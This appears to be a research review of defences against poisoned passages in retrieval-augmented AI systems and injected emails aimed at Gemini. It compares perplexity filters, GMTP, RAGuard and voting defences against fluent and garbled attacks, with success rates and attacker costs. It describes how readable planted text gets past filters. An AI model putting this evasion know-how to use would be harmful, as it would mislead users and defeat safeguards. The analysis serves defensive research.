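Suppose there is one poisoned passage for every 1,000 clean ones. If the check misses 5 per cent of the poisoned passages and removes 1 per cent of the clean ones, about one poisoned passage is left for every 20,000 clean ones. If every poisoned passage is fluent and the check misses them all, the proportion rises slightly, to one for every 990, because the check has removed only clean passages.

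### The same filter on two kinds of attack

Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on emails planted to make Gemini 1.5 reveal a user's passport number. They set the filter to flag 1 per cent of harmless emails and ran it against attacks that included Beam Search, which produces unreadable strings, and Actor Critic, which produces readable text.

| Attack | Text | Success with no defence, Flash | Success with no defence, Pro | Filter caught, Flash | Filter caught, Pro |
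|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 84.4% | 99.4% | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 97.6% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

TAP, another attack that writes readable text, also got past the filter every time on Pro. Scoring the text in windows of 20 tokens raised the share of unreadable strings caught to 90.5 per cent at the same false-positive rate, but this can't help when every part of the text reads normally.

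The samples were probably small, since 68.75 per cent is exactly 11 out of 16. If the readable attack also supplied 16 texts, the true detection rate could be up to about 17 per cent even though the filter caught none of them. That would still be far below the rate for unreadable strings. In later tests on Gemini 2.0, with the filter again set to a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

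Unlike a false passage, these emails contain commands, which helps the defender. When Shi and colleagues asked Gemini itself to look for an injected instruction, Pro detected all of the Actor Critic texts and 98.7 per cent of the TAP texts, while Flash detected 65.1 and 88.4 per cent respectively. The sentence about the pool contains no instruction for such a check to detect.

Readable attacks can also depend on their exact wording. Paraphrasing the emails cut Actor Critic's success rate to 1 per cent on Flash and zero on Pro, about as low as for the unreadable strings. TAP's rate was higher after paraphrasing, at 40 per cent on Flash and 36.4 per cent on Pro. A false opening time should survive paraphrasing better than either attack.

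### Detection rates in retrieval

Kim and colleagues tested Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov's "adversarial decoding", an attack that favours natural-sounding text. The table shows the share of retrieved poisoned passages that each filter removed.

| Collection | Perplexity, DPR | Perplexity, Contriever | GMTP, DPR | GMTP, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
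| HotpotQA | 61.7% | 66.5% | 100% | 96.7% |
| MS MARCO | 21.0% | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |

The same perplexity filter removed at least 99.6 per cent of the nonsense passages from PoisonedRAG and Phantom. Its removal rate did drop for fluent passages, but the individual percentages mean little because the attack used only five passages for each retriever. As with Phantom's five documents, the filter was repeating the same five decisions, so the percentages depend on which passages the retriever returned most often. On MS MARCO, Contriever returned poisoned passages 94 times, and the filter removed two of those.

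*Beyond Explicit Refusals* has a larger sample of planted texts, one for each of about 100 questions per collection. The attack makes answers vague instead of false, so that a user gets several polite sentences and no opening time. With Llama-2-7B as the scoring model, perplexity separated these passages from clean ones as follows:

| Collection | AUC |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.760 |
| Natural Questions | 0.548 |
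| FiQA | 0.197 |

On Natural Questions, the filter did little better than chance. On FiQA, a randomly chosen clean passage scored as *more* suspicious than a randomly chosen poisoned one about four times in five. The clean text probably accounts for much of the difference between datasets. HotpotQA's passages are encyclopedia prose with low perplexity, so a planted passage can stand out a little. FiQA is largely informal writing about money, and a language model's prose looks smooth by comparison.

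A defender could reverse the rule and flag passages with unusually low perplexity. That would raise the AUC on FiQA to 0.80 but lower it on HotpotQA to 0.24. It would also flag genuine text drafted with a language model.

*ADMIT*, which plants false evidence for fact-checking systems, reports an AUC of 0.23, another case in which the poison looked more natural than the clean text. The description of the test names a tokeniser but no model, as in Zou and colleagues' work, so it isn't clear whether GPT-2 would give a similar result. The reversal is still believable because a named model produced the same one on FiQA.

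In *ADMIT*, such a filter flagged so many clean passages that deleting everything it flagged would raise the share of poisoned passages in the collection from 10 per cent to at least 18 per cent.

Other tests of the text did no better. *ADMIT* tested FakeWatch, a classifier trained on real and fake news, on 500 planted and 500 clean passages from each collection. FakeWatch labelled nearly all the planted passages as real. A word-overlap test, meant to find passages that differ from the others retrieved with them, also failed because planted passages shared about as many words with each other as clean ones did.

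### Two defences that claim to hold

#### GMTP

GMTP removed nearly all the poisoned passages in the table above, even though they were meant to sound natural. It examines only the words that contribute most to the match with the question. With DPR on Natural Questions, the least probable of these words had an average probability of 0.0003 in the fluent poisoned passages, against 0.30 in relevant clean passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that the text still had to include improbable words to match the question. Fluent prose around those words lowers the passage's perplexity but leaves GMTP's score almost unchanged.

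The result therefore applies to passages that an attacker has optimised for retrieval while trying to keep them readable. It rests on the same five passages for each retriever. Kim and colleagues warn that GMTP may perform poorly on false information or biased news that nobody has optimised, which they didn't test. Their closest test used PoisonedRAG passages that were almost entirely ordinary false prose. GMTP removed 50 per cent of these on Natural Questions, 57 per cent on MS MARCO and 70 per cent on HotpotQA.

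#### RAGuard

Cheng and colleagues designed two attacks to get past RAGuard and conclude that it remained strongly resilient. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how its three tests work. Two of them check whether either half of a passage is hard to predict, and a passage that reads well throughout has no such half. It should fail these two tests about as often as clean text does, which leaves only the third test, for an unusually close match with the question, to distinguish it from clean text.

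On its own, that third test missed many PoisonedRAG passages, even though they contained strings optimised to match the question. A fluent passage without such a string might match the question less closely and be even harder to catch.

RAGuard missed only 7.3 to 8.2 per cent of prompt injections on the three main collections. The planted text in these attacks is usually a readable command, but whole-passage perplexity caught more than 60 per cent of the same texts, so they can't have been very fluent.

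A failed attack is also weaker evidence for a defence than it looks. Shi and colleagues adapted three attacks to each of eight defences, and in eight of the 24 combinations the adapted attack did worse than the original. They suspect that some defences make attacks harder to improve without making the model safer. When the people who built a defence also build the attack on it, a weak attack can easily make the defence look strong, so RAGuard's resilience needs an independent test.

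### What fluency costs the attacker

If readable text made attacks much weaker, perplexity checks would be useful even against attackers who know about them, because those attackers would have to choose between being caught and being ineffective. In 2023 this tradeoff looked likely. Jain and colleagues found that requiring a token search to keep perplexity low ruined its success against chat models. Fluent strings are so rare that a search changing one token at a time will struggle to find one that also scores well on the attack objective.

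Kim and colleagues' tests suggest that fluency still has a drawback for the attacker. They ran Phantom, which produces nonsense, and the natural-sounding attack with five passages each and the same 200 questions, so each attack could place a poisoned passage in the results at most 1,000 times. The last two columns show the share of questions that got the attacker's answer without a defence.

| Retriever and collection | Nonsense, times retrieved | Fluent, times retrieved | Nonsense, success | Fluent, success |
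|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, Natural Questions | 145 | 84 | 24.0% | 13.0% |
| DPR, HotpotQA | 447 | 133 | 60.0% | 20.5% |
| DPR, MS MARCO | 246 | 70 | 38.5% | 9.5% |
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 964 | 203 | 99.5% | 44.0% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 934 | 215 | 36.5% | 43.5% |
| Contriever, MS MARCO | 910 | 94 | 91.0% | 12.5% |

The retrievers returned the fluent passages between 42 and 90 per cent less often than Phantom's. The fluent passages also succeeded less often in five of the table's six rows. In the remaining row, HotpotQA with Contriever, they succeeded more often even though the retriever returned them far less, so nonsense text may also make an attack less effective once the answering model reads it. Phantom and the natural-sounding attack differ in more than fluency, so the table can't isolate the effect of fluency.

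Other results since 2025 show almost no disadvantage to making the attack fluent. With no defence, the readable attacks on Gemini succeeded between 82 and 98 per cent of the time, close to the range for the unreadable attack, and one of them, TAP, generally needed the fewest queries to prepare. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the planted passage reached the top five for 94 to 100 per cent of questions, and the attack succeeded for 80 to 98 per cent with GTR-base as the retriever. *ADMIT* reports an average success rate of 86 per cent. In its cost test, a fluent passage worked for 65 of 100 claims within five attempts, at an average of 1.3 US cents each.

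The two groups of retrieval results probably differ because of how many questions each passage had to work for. Kim and colleagues' five fluent passages had to match any question that mentioned an iPhone. In *ADMIT* and *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, each passage targeted a single claim or question, and plain false prose had often been enough for that in the PoisonedRAG tests. Fluency therefore adds little difficulty for an attacker with one target.

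An attacker who wants to affect every question has a harder time staying fluent. In the 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues, a single nonsense passage could reach the top results for most unseen questions with Contriever. A readable passage probably couldn't do that, because it has to be about a particular subject. Jain and colleagues' finding still describes token search fairly well, but it doesn't show that attackers in general must give up success to gain fluency.

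A perplexity check therefore removes the most efficient way to attack many questions at once. To corrupt the answers to a thousand unrelated questions with fluent text, an attacker would need about a thousand passages. At 1.3 cents each, these would cost about 13 dollars, which is too little to deter an attacker, but getting them all into the collection unnoticed would still be an obstacle.

### Checks that do not depend on style

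#### Comparing answers across passages

A system can have the model answer from each passage separately and then take a vote. If three passages say the pool opens at nine and two say six, the system answers nine, however well written the other two are. RobustRAG works roughly this way. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, it answered 53 to 63 per cent of questions correctly under PoisonedRAG, compared with none without a defence. In tests by Kim and colleagues, with five planted passages and ten retrieved, it answered only 7 to 27 per cent correctly.

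Voting can even help the attacker. *ADMIT* gives the attack's success rate with five planted passages among ten retrieved:

| Collection | No defence | One vote per passage | One vote per group of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (general claims) | 63% | 93% | 54% |
| HealthVer (health) | 59% | 78% | 43% |
| SciFact (science) | 82% | 98% | 52% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 67% | 87% | 48% |

A likely reason is that many clean passages don't settle the claim when the model reads them alone, whereas every planted passage is written to settle it. Grouping similar passages first may leave five planted ones with a single vote. Adding a passage from the model's own knowledge and choosing the most confident group did better on FEVER, at 33 per cent, but worse on SciFact, at 62 per cent.

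These methods can also greatly reduce accuracy. TrustRAG, which removes tight groups of passages and then draws on the model's own knowledge, held the natural-sounding attack's success rate to at most 1 per cent in tests by Kim and colleagues. But with Contriever on Natural Questions, it reduced correct answers from 63 to 25 per cent when there was no attack, while GMTP left 58 per cent correct.

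#### Looking for groups of near-copies

GuardRAG removes the most suspicious group of similar passages from the search results. Because it compares passages with one another, it should detect a group of fluent near-copies as well as it detects a group of garbled ones. But a single planted passage forms no group, and in *ADMIT* one such passage among ten reversed GPT-4o's verdict on 21 to 48 per cent of claims. Retrieving more clean text may not reduce its effect. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the attack on Natural Questions succeeded slightly more often with ten retrieved passages than with four, for all three answering models.

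#### Provenance and edit control

A system can also record who added each text and when, limit who may add to the collection, and hold back a burst of new pages from an unknown account. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* acknowledges that strong controls of this kind could weaken its attack, and *ADMIT* notes that real fact-checking systems also use the source, publisher and date, which its text-only tests leave out. Neither paper measures how much these defenses help. They would be most effective against an attacker who needs to add a thousand passages and least effective against an employee with permission to edit the pool's page.
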